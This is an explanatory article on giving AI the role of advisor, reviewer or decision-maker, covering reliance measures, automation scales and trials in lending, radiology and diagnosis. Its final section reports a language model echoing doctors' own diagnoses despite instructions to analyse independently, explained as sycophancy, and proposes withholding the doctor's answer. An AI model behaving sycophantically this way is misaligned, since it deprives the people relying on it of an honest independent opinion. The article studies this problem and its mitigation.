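# Assigning AI the role of advisor, reviewer or decision-maker, and how the role affects reliance

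## The three roles and the choices behind them

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person and an AI system judge the same question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a borrower will repay. They don't always make the same mistakes, so in principle the two together can do better than either alone. Whether they do depends on how good each is and how the work is arranged between them. A hospital or bank has to decide who looks at a case first, what the AI shows the person, whose answer takes effect and who is responsible for a wrong one. Psychologists, computer scientists and doctors have compared many such arrangements, mostly to find out which ones let people catch the AI's errors without rejecting its correct answers.

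Suppose a baker asks a bank for a £40,000 loan. The bank's model estimates from accounts and credit history whether a borrower will default, and its output for the baker is "decline".

As an *advisor*, the AI gives its view on a case to a person who then decides. The loan officer might see the model's output as soon as she opens the file, read as much of the rest as she thinks necessary, and make her decision. As a *reviewer*, the AI examines a judgment a person has already made and may object to it. The officer might read the file on her own and enter "approve", and the software would then warn her that her answer conflicts with the model's. She can keep her answer or change it. When the AI is the *decision-maker*, the refusal goes out to the baker automatically and stands unless an officer steps in. The model and its output are the same in all three arrangements, but the baker may get the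 loan under one and not under another.

Advisors and reviewers are easy to confuse because an advisor's output can also arrive after the person has answered. However, only a reviewer's output depends on that answer. For example, an advisor displays "decline" whatever the officer has entered, while a reviewer displays a warning if she entered "approve" and nothing if she entered "decline".

### Four choices in each role

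Each role bundles four choices, which usually come in these combinations:

| Choice | Advisor | Reviewer | Decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | AI first or person first | Person first | AI first; a person may never look |
| Content of the AI's output | A recommendation, a probability, evidence | An objection, or nothing | An outcome |
| Final say | The person | Usually the person | The AI, unless someone steps in |
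| Responsibility | Usually the person | Usually the person | Whoever the organisation or the law names |

The person can see the AI's output before judging (AI-first) or only after recording a provisional judgment of their own (human-first). An advisor can be used in either order, so a bank that has decided to use its model "as an advisor" still has to decide when the officer sees the output.

It also hasn't decided what the officer sees. *Is It Best to Have It All* (Chang, 2014), a thesis on conflicting expert advice, lists five kinds of advice that psychologists distinguish. For the baker's loan, an advisor could recommend an option ("approve it"), recommend against one ("don't offer the ten-year term"), supply neutral information about the options ("sales fell last winter and recovered in spring"), suggest a way of going about the decision ("look at cash flow before collateral"), or offer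 moral support ("this is a hard one, take your time"). The psychologists who drew up the list found that decision makers responded best to neutral information, but this shows what people like and doesn't establish what makes them accurate.

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) varied the content the AI showed while keeping the other choices fixed. In the experiment, 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Everyone answered first, then saw the AI's output, then gave a final answer. One version of the AI recommended a category and highlighted the words behind the recommendation. Another showed evidence for and against every category and recommended none. A third showed evidence against whatever category the participant had picked, even when the model agreed with the pick. The paper calls all three versions roles, but the first two are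 advisors that display different information. Only the third is a reviewer, and an unusual one, because it always plays devil's advocate. Which version helped people most depended on how accurate the model was, so content should be a separate decision.

The final say comes in degrees. A bank officer may have to approve each of the AI's refusals before it goes out, have an hour to stop it, or hear of it only when the applicant complains. Whoever has the final say may or may not be held responsible for errors. A bank could give its officers the final say and still take responsibility for every error itself. It could also discipline an officer for a refusal she had only ten seconds to stop, an arrangement that is much worse but easy to adopt without meaning to.

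### How reliance goes wrong

Over-reliance means reaching a wrong answer by following wrong AI output. Suppose the baker would have repaid the loan. The officer is leaning towards approving it, sees the AI's recommendation to decline, and declines. The bank will probably never discover the mistake, because it cannot observe repayment on a loan it did not make.

Under-reliance means reaching a wrong answer even though the AI's output was correct. For example, the model correctly flags a borrower who is in trouble, but the officer likes the business plan and approves the loan, and the borrower defaults. This error does show up in the accounts, so a bank that judges its officers only by losses will notice under-reliance on a warning long before it notices over-reliance on one.

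The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that this requires telling good output from bad. Someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will get good results but is still, in their phrase, "merely complying". They also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. The two can differ. For example, an officer with forty files to clear by five o'clock may distrust the model and follow it anyway.

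Anchoring and automation bias help to explain these errors. Anchoring is the influence of the first answer a person sees on the answer they finally give. For example, a loan officer who would have decided to lend £30,000 by herself might see the model's figure of £10,000 first and settle on £18,000, even if she has read the whole file. Automation bias is accepting automated output instead of checking for oneself, as when the loan officer sees "approve" and never opens the bank statements. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* made the same mistake in 1995. The ship's satellite receiver lost the signal and the autopilot steered by estimated positions, but the crew kept trusting the display until the ship ran aground off Massachusetts.

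In a human-first arrangement, the officer can anchor on her own provisional judgment just as firmly as she might on the AI's answer, and so resist the AI's output when it is correct. Seeing advice first also does not always draw people towards it. *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015) reports five studies in which people who saw advice before forming an opinion adjusted away from it, and ended with fewer estimates close to the advice than people who had judged independently and then revised. The case for either order therefore has to rest on experiments with the kind of task at hand, not on a general appeal to anchoring.

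### Judges, advisors and levels of automation

Psychologists were studying advice between people well before anyone ran these experiments with AI. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced a set-up called the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" is the person who decides. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) explains that the set-up was meant for the ordinary case in which one person asks for advice and then decides alone. Research on groups mostly looked at equal partners who decide together, and research on individuals left other people out. In the standard experiment, the judge forms an opinion, receives advice and gives a final answer, which is the outcome and the judge's responsibility.

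Many of these experiments had no live advisor. The judge saw either numbers generated by a computer or answers from an earlier experiment. So replacing the advisor with an AI model was a small change, and most AI experiments of this kind still use the same basic design.

Older studies consistently find that people give advice too little weight. They typically move their estimate about 30 percent of the way towards the advisor's, whereas averaging the two would move it 50 percent. Treffenstädt cites research in which people discounted statistical forecasts that were better than their own judgment, even when they could see the outcomes afterwards. An early explanation was that people anchor on their own first answer. Later comparisons favoured two others: people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's, and they overrate their own opinion. Readers of this literature will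 expect people to rely too little on AI, which is a useful corrective to the usual worry that people accept its advice blindly.

Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, reviewed the first decade of this research, and Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, reviewed 143 later articles. About four in five of these used laboratory experiments. Typically, participants answer quantitative questions within minutes, see an anonymous peer's opinion whether they want it or not, and stand to gain or lose a small payment. They hold no position in an organisation and will never meet the advisor again. Researchers can learn a good deal about order and content from such experiments, but much less about responsibility, because the participants have no licence, boss or patients.

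Engineers reached the same questions through their work on machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and examined how the operator's control varies with the degree of automation. Engineers in that field distinguished sharing control, where person and computer work on a task at the same time, from trading it, where one hands the task to the other. The report's lasting contribution was a ten-level scale of automation.

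SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, includes a version of the scale in an article on air traffic control. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 2 it suggests many ways to do the task, at level 3 it puts them in order of priority, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. By level 10 it acts without consulting anyone. The computer goes from advisor to decision-maker between levels 5 and 6, and the only difference on screen can be what happens when nobody presses a button.

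Such scales treated automation as a matter of degree. Engineers had traditionally given a task either to the human or to the machine, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), and intermediate levels were a way of keeping the operator involved. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and added that a system can automate each part to a different degree. A bank handling loan applications might automate the first two parts almost entirely, leave the choice to an officer, and have software send the letter. They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. The loan officer who used to assess borrowers now checks the model's assessments,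 which takes a different skill.

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the published descriptions of the levels. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a fellow human factors researcher that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match real-life observations. The scale also has no place for the reviewer. At every level where the computer does anything, its output comes before the human's approval or veto, so no level describes a person who judges first and a computer that then objects. Because the scale is a single line from "human does it all" to "computer does it all", it shows who has the final say but little about the other three choices.

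### When the name and the practice part

A role's name describes how a system is meant to be used, but people may use it quite differently. Suppose the bank calls its model an advisor, the model is right on 90 files in 100, and the officer accepts its output on every one. The result is 90 right decisions and 10 wrong ones, the same as if the model had decided alone. If people always accept an advisor's advice, the advisor is in effect the decision-maker, although a person still takes the blame.

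The drift can go the other way. If officers reopen every automatic refusal and reassess the file from scratch, the AI meant to decide is in effect only advising, through a slower process. A reviewer's role can also change if officers who know that a warning will catch their slips start entering hasty answers and waiting to see whether it appears. The AI's check then becomes the first careful look at the file.

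Milyavsky and Gvili, whose work the journal newsletter OBHDP (2024) summarised, proposed that people treat the same information differently when it is called "advice" rather than "opinion". Calling it advice increased people's trust in the source and the source's influence on them, apparently because advice signals a wish to help. They studied information from other people, so it is a guess that the effect extends to software. If it does, a bank that calls its model an advisor to sound modest may be making its officers more inclined to follow it.

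The law has its own tests of who really decided. For anyone running the arrangement, the practical test is how often people depart from the AI's output and whether they do so in the right cases. Measurement therefore comes before all four choices, because a bank that can't tell over-reliance from justified agreement can't compare two designs. Order is the first choice because it limits the later ones. A reviewer, for example, needs a human judgment to review. Content is next, ranging from plain recommendations to playing devil's advocate to checking finished decisions, followed by the final say. Radiology trials have tested several combinations of order and final say on real patients, so they are covered before responsibility. Responsibility comes last because it is fair to hold people accountable only for decisions they could in practice have changed, and testing and monitoring have to establish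 whether they could.

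## Measuring reliance before choosing a role

An organisation choosing a role for an AI needs to know how often its people are right without the AI, how often the AI is right without them, and how often both are wrong about the same case. It can measure this by having its people and the AI judge the same cases separately, then comparing their answers with what turned out to be true. A hospital can use old scans of patients it has followed up. This is harder for a bank, which knows the outcomes only of loans its officers approved.

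Suppose the bank manages it anyway. A loan officer and the model each judge the same 1,000 files and predict, yes or no, whether the borrower will repay. The officer is right in 80% of them and the model in 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the officer is wrong equally often on the files the model gets right and the files it gets wrong. Multiplying the rates then gives the number of files in each of four groups, depending on who is right. For example, both are right in 0.8 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 720 files.

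| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 720 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 180 | 20 |

The officer and the model agree on 740 files, where she has little reason to change her answer. The model's output can make a difference in the other 260. If she always knew whether she or the model was right, she would end with 980 correct answers.

That ceiling depends on how far the errors coincide. If all 100 of the model's errors fell among the officer's 200, she would never be right when the model was wrong, so her best possible score would be 90%, from copying the model. If none of them coincided, perfect choices would give 100%. Assuming independent errors is probably optimistic for lending, because a file with muddled accounts is hard for everybody. In medicine, there is some evidence that people and AI systems make usefully different errors. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives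 make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases, in which groups combining people and AI systems did better than groups of only people or only AI systems, because the two make systematically different errors.

The officer has no group to average out her mistakes, so she has to work out whether she or the model is wrong each time they disagree. She can do this only if the model's errors have a pattern. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which they can't. A model that misjudges seasonal businesses makes systematic errors, and an officer who knows the trade can catch them. If all the errors were random, the most accurate policy would be to always follow whichever of the two is better on average.

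### Four outcomes of a disagreement

Schemmer and colleagues sort the disagreements in a human-first arrangement into four outcomes. The names below follow *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025). The numbers are based on a hypothetical officer who adopts correct opposing advice 34% of the time and rejects wrong opposing advice 80% of the time. Both rates come from research on who should have the final say.

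| Provisional judgment | AI's output | Final answer | Outcome | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 61 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance | 119 |

Her final score is 720 + 64 + 61 = 845, or about 84.5%. The model improved her accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, but the bank would have made 55 fewer errors by letting the model decide alone.

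Schemmer and colleagues summarise such behaviour in two rates, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes out in full:

- Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ all cases where only the AI was right at first. Here it is 61 ÷ 180, or 34%.
- Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ all cases where only the person was right at first. Here it is 64 ÷ 80, or 80%.

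Both rates would be 100% for someone with perfect judgment about advice. Measuring them separately shows that the officer's main problem in this example is rejecting correct advice. Even if she rejected every piece of wrong advice, her accuracy would reach only 86.1%. To match the model while still rejecting 80% of its wrong advice, she would have to accept about 64% of its correct opposing advice, nearly twice as much as she does now. Accepting all of its advice would also get her to 90%, which is better than her current judgment. Someone who set out only to reduce blind acceptance could miss this, which is a good reason to measure reliance before redesigning anything.

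### Why over-reliance scores from different studies don't match

Researchers disagree about what to divide by. Ma and colleagues, in their experiment on sorting news items, used an agreement fraction, a switch fraction, and versions of over-reliance and under-reliance that count over all the AI's wrong or correct output. Others count only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first. The officer's results come out like this:

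| Measure | Formula | Officer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers matching the AI's ÷ all final answers | 817 ÷ 1,000 = 82% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 77 ÷ 260 = 30% |
| Over-reliance, over all wrong advice | Wrong final answers when the AI was wrong ÷ all wrong AI output | 36 ÷ 100 = 36% |
| Over-reliance, as switches | Switches from right to wrong ÷ cases where only the person was right at first | 16 ÷ 80 = 20% |
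| Under-reliance, over all correct advice | Wrong final answers when the AI was right ÷ all correct AI output | 119 ÷ 900 = 13% |
| Under-reliance, as failures to switch | Wrong answers kept ÷ cases where only the AI was right at first | 119 ÷ 180 = 66% |

Raees and Papangelis give another version in an appendix to their review. They divide each kind of error by the total number of initial disagreements, which would put the officer's over-reliance at 6% and her under-reliance at 46%.

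The same behaviour by one officer can therefore give an over-reliance score of 6%, 20% or 36%. The way reliance is counted also changes which of her two faults looks bigger. Counted over all advice, over-reliance looks bigger (36% against 13%), and a manager might respond by making the model's output less prominent. Counted within disagreements, under-reliance is far bigger (66% against 20%), and the same manager might make the output more prominent.

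Task difficulty also affects the count over all wrong advice. A trainee using the same model might be right in only 60% of files but reject wrong opposing advice 80% of the time, just as the officer does. The trainee and the model would both be wrong in 40 files, compared with 20 for the officer and the model. The trainee's over-reliance would be 52%, although only 12 of those 52 errors involve abandoning a right answer. The switch measure would stay at 20%. A researcher comparing the officer's 36% with the trainee's 52% might conclude that trainees are more gullible, when they are only worse at assessing loans.

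A bank that wants to know how many of the model's errors its officers accept should include every case of wrong advice in its count, since a bad loan costs the same whether the model persuaded the officer or she would have approved it anyway. Schemmer and colleagues prefer to count switches because they think it matters ethically whether the AI convinced someone to accept a wrong answer or the person could not have solved the case alone. Like von Felten and colleagues, they leave out cases where the person initially agreed with the AI, because nobody can tell whether someone who gave the same answer before and after the advice was relying on it. But an unsure officer might have taken a second look at a bad file if the model had not confirmed her mistake, and a measure based on switches misses that effect.

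Reliance is also harder to measure when a question has more than two possible answers, as in Ma and colleagues' experiment. If the right answer was "entertainment", a participant who answered "politics", saw the AI recommend "business" and stuck with "politics" would count as over-relying despite having ignored the AI.

Researchers disagree about the terms for reliance as well as how to calculate it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten checked final answers against the AI's output, ten used the outcomes that Schemmer and colleagues defined, and two used a scheme for measuring how far technology dominates the user. Suppose someone starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's right one. This is appropriate reliance under the first scheme, correct AI reliance under Schemmer and colleagues', and "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance scheme. Thirteen of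 the experiments reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, so for several of them readers can't check whether people avoided bad advice by ignoring advice in general.

Researchers could avoid most of this by publishing not just percentages but the number of cases with each combination of provisional judgment, AI output and final answer. Anyone could then calculate the measure they needed. Numerical estimates require a different measure, called weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and their first estimate. The finding that people move about 30 percent of the way towards a human advisor's estimate corresponds to a weight of advice of about 0.3.

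### Measuring without a provisional judgment

In an AI-first arrangement there is no provisional judgment to compare with. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work with what remains. They classify each final answer as adhering to the AI's recommendation or overriding it, and as right or wrong. The AI's accuracy is then correct adherence plus wrong overrides, because in both cases the AI was right. Final accuracy is correct adherence plus correct overrides. Subtracting one from the other gives

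final accuracy = AI accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides.

A person therefore improves on the AI only by making more correct overrides than wrong ones. The same equation applies in a human-first arrangement. The loan officer overrides the model correctly 64 times and wrongly 119 times, so she gets 845 files right, 55 fewer than the model's 900.

This measurement requires only a log of the AI's output, the officers' final answers and the correct answers. From the log, the bank can check whether officers using the AI do better than the AI would alone. To learn whether they also do better than they would without the AI, the bank needs some officers who work without it. The bank can't tell from the log why an officer went along with a wrong recommendation, because she may have been swayed by it or may have made the same mistake by herself.

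A bank that intends to show the model's output first has to test it that way, even though it will learn less about each error than if it asked everyone for a provisional judgment. People can anchor on their own first answer, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, so a test that asked for one would measure a human-first arrangement.

### Agreement rates and trust questionnaires

Organisations often have an agreement rate available, because software logs it automatically and nobody has to find out who was right. Schoeffer and colleagues use a small example to show how little can be learned from it. An AI makes ten recommendations, seven of them correct, and a person follows seven of the ten, so the agreement rate is 70%. All ten of the person's final decisions are correct if the three overrides fall on the AI's three errors, but only four are correct if the overrides all fall on correct recommendations.

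A high agreement rate can also be mostly coincidence. The loan officer's final answer matches the model's in 817 files, but in 740 of those she had already reached the same answer without it. She rejects most of the advice that could have helped her, so a manager would be wrong to read "82% agreement" as a sign that she relies heavily on the model.

Measuring reliance by whether the advice was correct helps, provided that right and wrong advice are scored separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether written explanations improved appropriate reliance, using a single score for all trials. The score rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. However, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. Explanations had a similar effect on people's willingness to follow the AI whether it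 was right or wrong. When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise a pooled score, even if they are no better at spotting its errors.

Trust questionnaires are even further from behaviour. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collected self-reports alongside the behavioural measures, and trust was one of the most common subjects. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, people who reported more trust followed the AI's advice more often across the whole sample, with a moderate correlation of 0.425. But the correlation was negative within each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation or none. It was −0.35 in two groups and a weak −0.17 in the third, which could have been chance. The overall correlation must therefore come from differences between the groups, and the questionnaire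 would not have identified the over-reliant people within any one group.

Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) distrusted AI answers, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied heavily on those answers. They trusted human experts more, but social barriers discouraged them from turning to them. Because this evidence comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, it shows how the pattern can arise but not how common it is. A trust score might help a bank predict whether officers will open an optional tool, but not whether they will notice when the tool is wrong.

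### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

Comparing accuracy avoids the disagreement over how to measure reliance, as long as a study reports results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 comparisons from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

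The combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, with a medium-to-large effect size of 0.64. They did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a small effect size of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The loan officer fits this pattern because she gets more answers right than she would unaided, but fewer than the model would alone.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and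 colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is a plausible guess, and it is discouraging for the common plan of putting a weaker human in charge of a stronger machine as a safeguard.

A bank or hospital can draw only limited conclusions from these averages. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results apply mostly to AI advisors and provide little evidence about reviewers or automatic decisions. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from fixed options, where the average loss was 0.27. Tasks that involved creating something showed an average gain of 0.19, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Results also varied enormously, and almost none of the variation came from sampling error, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular arrangement. Average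 accuracy is also not always the right target, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person who lowers it may still be worth having if they prevent rare and very serious errors.

A later meta-analysis still found the loss, although earlier results had given reason to think it was fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The same team's later work, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI that AI agents run and update. By 26 October 2026 it held 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The two intervals for the shortfall overlap a good deal, so they aren't good evidence that the problem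 has got worse.

The larger shortfall comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. Researchers in this field still mostly ask whether AI helps people, but a bank choosing between an AI advisor and an AI decision-maker also needs to know how people and AI together compare with the AI alone. Agents could also have missed or misread studies. The team checked 30 papers at each stage by hand, and a second AI system from a different company rechecked the numbers in 30 papers and found no errors. Leaving out unusual experiments shrinks the loss to 0.20. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the team treats this as something to test in future experiments, not an established cause.

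Berger, Burton and colleagues object in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) that the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions in which participants found out the right answers as they went. In those conditions, people working with AI did slightly better than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of 0.12, compared with −0.17 in the other conditions, but neither figure is clearly different from zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the ones that offered it may have differed in other ways.

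*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a chatbot whose first four answers were all right, mixed or all wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong chatbot still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the consistently right one 38%. Jones and colleagues measured persuasion, not whether the pair outperformed the chatbot, so the result supports only part of Berger and colleagues' case. But it means that an experiment with instant feedback will make an arrangement look better than it is if its users won't get that feedback in practice. Loan officers,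 for example, learn how a loan turned out only months or years later, if at all.

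## Choosing whether the person or the AI judges first

Suppose the bank has measured how its officers use the model and now has to decide when they should see its output. An officer can see "decline" as soon as she opens the baker's file, after she has entered her own answer, or only if she clicks a button to request it. She has the final say in all three cases.

### How timing could change an answer

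Seeing the model's output at once gives the officer the most information while she reads. If the model recommends declining, she can search the accounts for the reason. But she may anchor on the model's answer and stop reading if she finds no quick reason to reject it.

Making a provisional judgment requires the officer to read the file and form a view before the model can influence it, but it also commits her to that view. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, draw on psychology to explain this commitment. People don't like to discard work they have already done, they look for evidence that supports what they have said, and they tend to regret reversing a decision even when the reversal improved the result. Reopening a finished file also takes effort, because the officer has to recall and reweigh the details. These pressures are the same whether the model is right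 or wrong, so commitment should protect her from bad advice but also stop her from using good advice.

With advice on request, the officer has to recognize when she needs help. If she asks only about files that puzzle her, wrong output can't mislead her about the rest. But she is least able to spot the model's mistakes in those puzzling files, and she won't ask at all when she is confidently wrong.

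### Radiologists who kept their answers and mock jurors who didn't

Fogliato and colleagues tested the first two timings on 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red flag next to those scoring 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the image, while the other eight saw it after recording provisional answers, which they could then revise.

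When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first radiologists reported it 71% of the time and the human-first radiologists 65%. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, where the correct answer is most certain, the AI-first group was more accurate than the human-first group when the AI was right (96% versus 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% versus 66%). The human-first group changed only 70 of its 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, and kept about 95% of the answers that conflicted with it.

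Overall accuracy was 91% for AI-first, 90% for human-first and 94% for the AI alone. These figures are not very informative because only 7% of the findings were present, and marking every finding absent would have scored 93%, higher than either group. Separating the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong is more informative, but the results are only suggestive because the study had 19 participants and used a lenient 10% threshold for statistical significance.

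Human-first radiologists took no longer on average (191 seconds per image against 189), but they found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group. AI-first radiologists were also more inclined to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. For critical findings that they had marked and the AI had not flagged, they wanted one 22% of the time, against 9% in the human-first group. So the AI-first radiologists followed the AI more and were also more willing to treat a disagreement as a reason for doubt.

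People stuck to their provisional answers much less in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Members of the public read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also rated each case, and its rating of the last one contradicted the witnesses. Of the 74 people who judged first, 66% initially rated that case correctly, but only 43% still did after seeing the AI's rating. Of the 76 who saw the AI's rating first, 34% rated the case correctly, and the difference between 43% and 34% could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, 260 people rated nine cases, three of which the AI rated wrongly. After seeing the AI's ratings, 31% of the people who judged first and 30% of those who saw the AI's ratings first got all of those three cases right.

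Few people adopted the AI's wrong rating. In the first experiment, 10 people in the human-first group and 15 in the AI-first group did, while over 40% of each group moved to "medium", which was also wrong. Counting only switches to the AI's answer would therefore understate the harm done by the bad advice.

The radiologists were professionals doing familiar work, which may be why they held on to their answers and the mock jurors did not. The screens also differed. The radiologists' provisional answers stayed in place unless they changed them, whereas the jurors saw the AI's rating with buttons to confirm or modify it, so their own earlier answer was no longer the default. Neither experiment tested the effect of this difference, but a bank that wants provisional judgments to protect its officers from bad advice should probably ask "Do you want to change your answer?" rather than "Do you accept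 the model's answer?"

Earlier experiments with laypeople were also inconclusive. Fogliato and colleagues cite one that found marginal gains when people judged first, another that found no difference, and a third in which people who judged first relied less on wrong advice.

### A randomised trial with 70 doctors

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of the two orders in medicine. Seventy American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written it.

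The AI, GPT-4 with custom instructions, analyzed the case and produced a table comparing its analysis with the doctor's and commenting on each diagnosis. The doctors could then discuss the case with it. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group had the AI's analysis from the start. The 43 in the human-first group wrote a full answer using ordinary references, pasted it into the system with the case, and then kept or revised their answer.

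| Arrangement | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 146 | 75% |
| Human-first | 146 | 82% |
| AI-first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the median. Neither group of doctors did better than the AI. The score without AI comes from the human-first group's provisional answers, so the 254 cases in the trial are the 146 and 108 done with AI. The human-first doctors therefore had a second look at each case as well as the AI's help, and the second look could account for part of their improvement.

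The 3-point difference between the orders was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of human-first to 7.6 in favour of AI-first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so the result makes a large overall difference unlikely but does not show that the orders are equally good.

Doctors in the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps combined, the parts of the answer that matter most to a patient. This is the best evidence in favour of AI-first in diagnosis, but the interval is wide and the measure was a secondary outcome in a self-described exploratory trial. The two groups also differed in more than order. For example, the comparison table was optional in the AI-first group but appeared automatically in the human-first group, where the AI failed to produce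 it in 10% of cases.

The human-first doctors answered both before and after getting the AI's help, so their answers show where it did harm. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven scores fell by one point on a four-point scale, and one fell by two. The AI-first doctors recorded no provisional answers, so any similar falls in their group would have gone undetected. The 12 falls are therefore not evidence that human-first is worse.

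### When the person's answer influences the AI

When doctors judged first, their answers influenced the AI's second opinion. Everett and colleagues noticed in the transcripts that the AI's analysis often resembled what the doctor had just pasted in, even though its instructions told it to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's. They checked 29 cases from each group, matched by case. In the human-first sample, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had seen only the case, its list included all three of a human-first doctor's diagnoses for the same case 3% of the time. The overlap in next steps was 52% in the human-first sample and 24% when the AI had seen only the case.

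The AI listed five diagnoses. If three of them came from the doctor, only two were left for anything she had missed, and she would also see her own ideas apparently confirmed. An AI is most useful when it is right and the person is wrong, which happens less often if it copies the person's answer. Everett and colleagues didn't measure whether the AI's analysis became less accurate, but this may be one reason the doctors who judged first did worse on the decisions that mattered most.

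One explanation is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. *Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) offers a more basic explanation. It proves, under stated assumptions about how a language model processes text, that earlier text always has some influence on later output, because the model computes each new word from the text before it. Telling a model to ignore the doctor's answer therefore doesn't remove that answer's influence. The proof doesn't show that the influence is large in any particular system, and the 12 models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old. A hospital should test its own model by running the same cases with and without a doctor's answer attached.

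The way to prevent the problem is to withhold the person's answer from the model:

1. The software sends the model the case alone and stores its analysis.
2. The doctor records a provisional judgment somewhere the model can't read it.
3. The software shows the doctor the stored analysis, unchanged.
4. If she wants a comparison, a separate request gives the model both answers.

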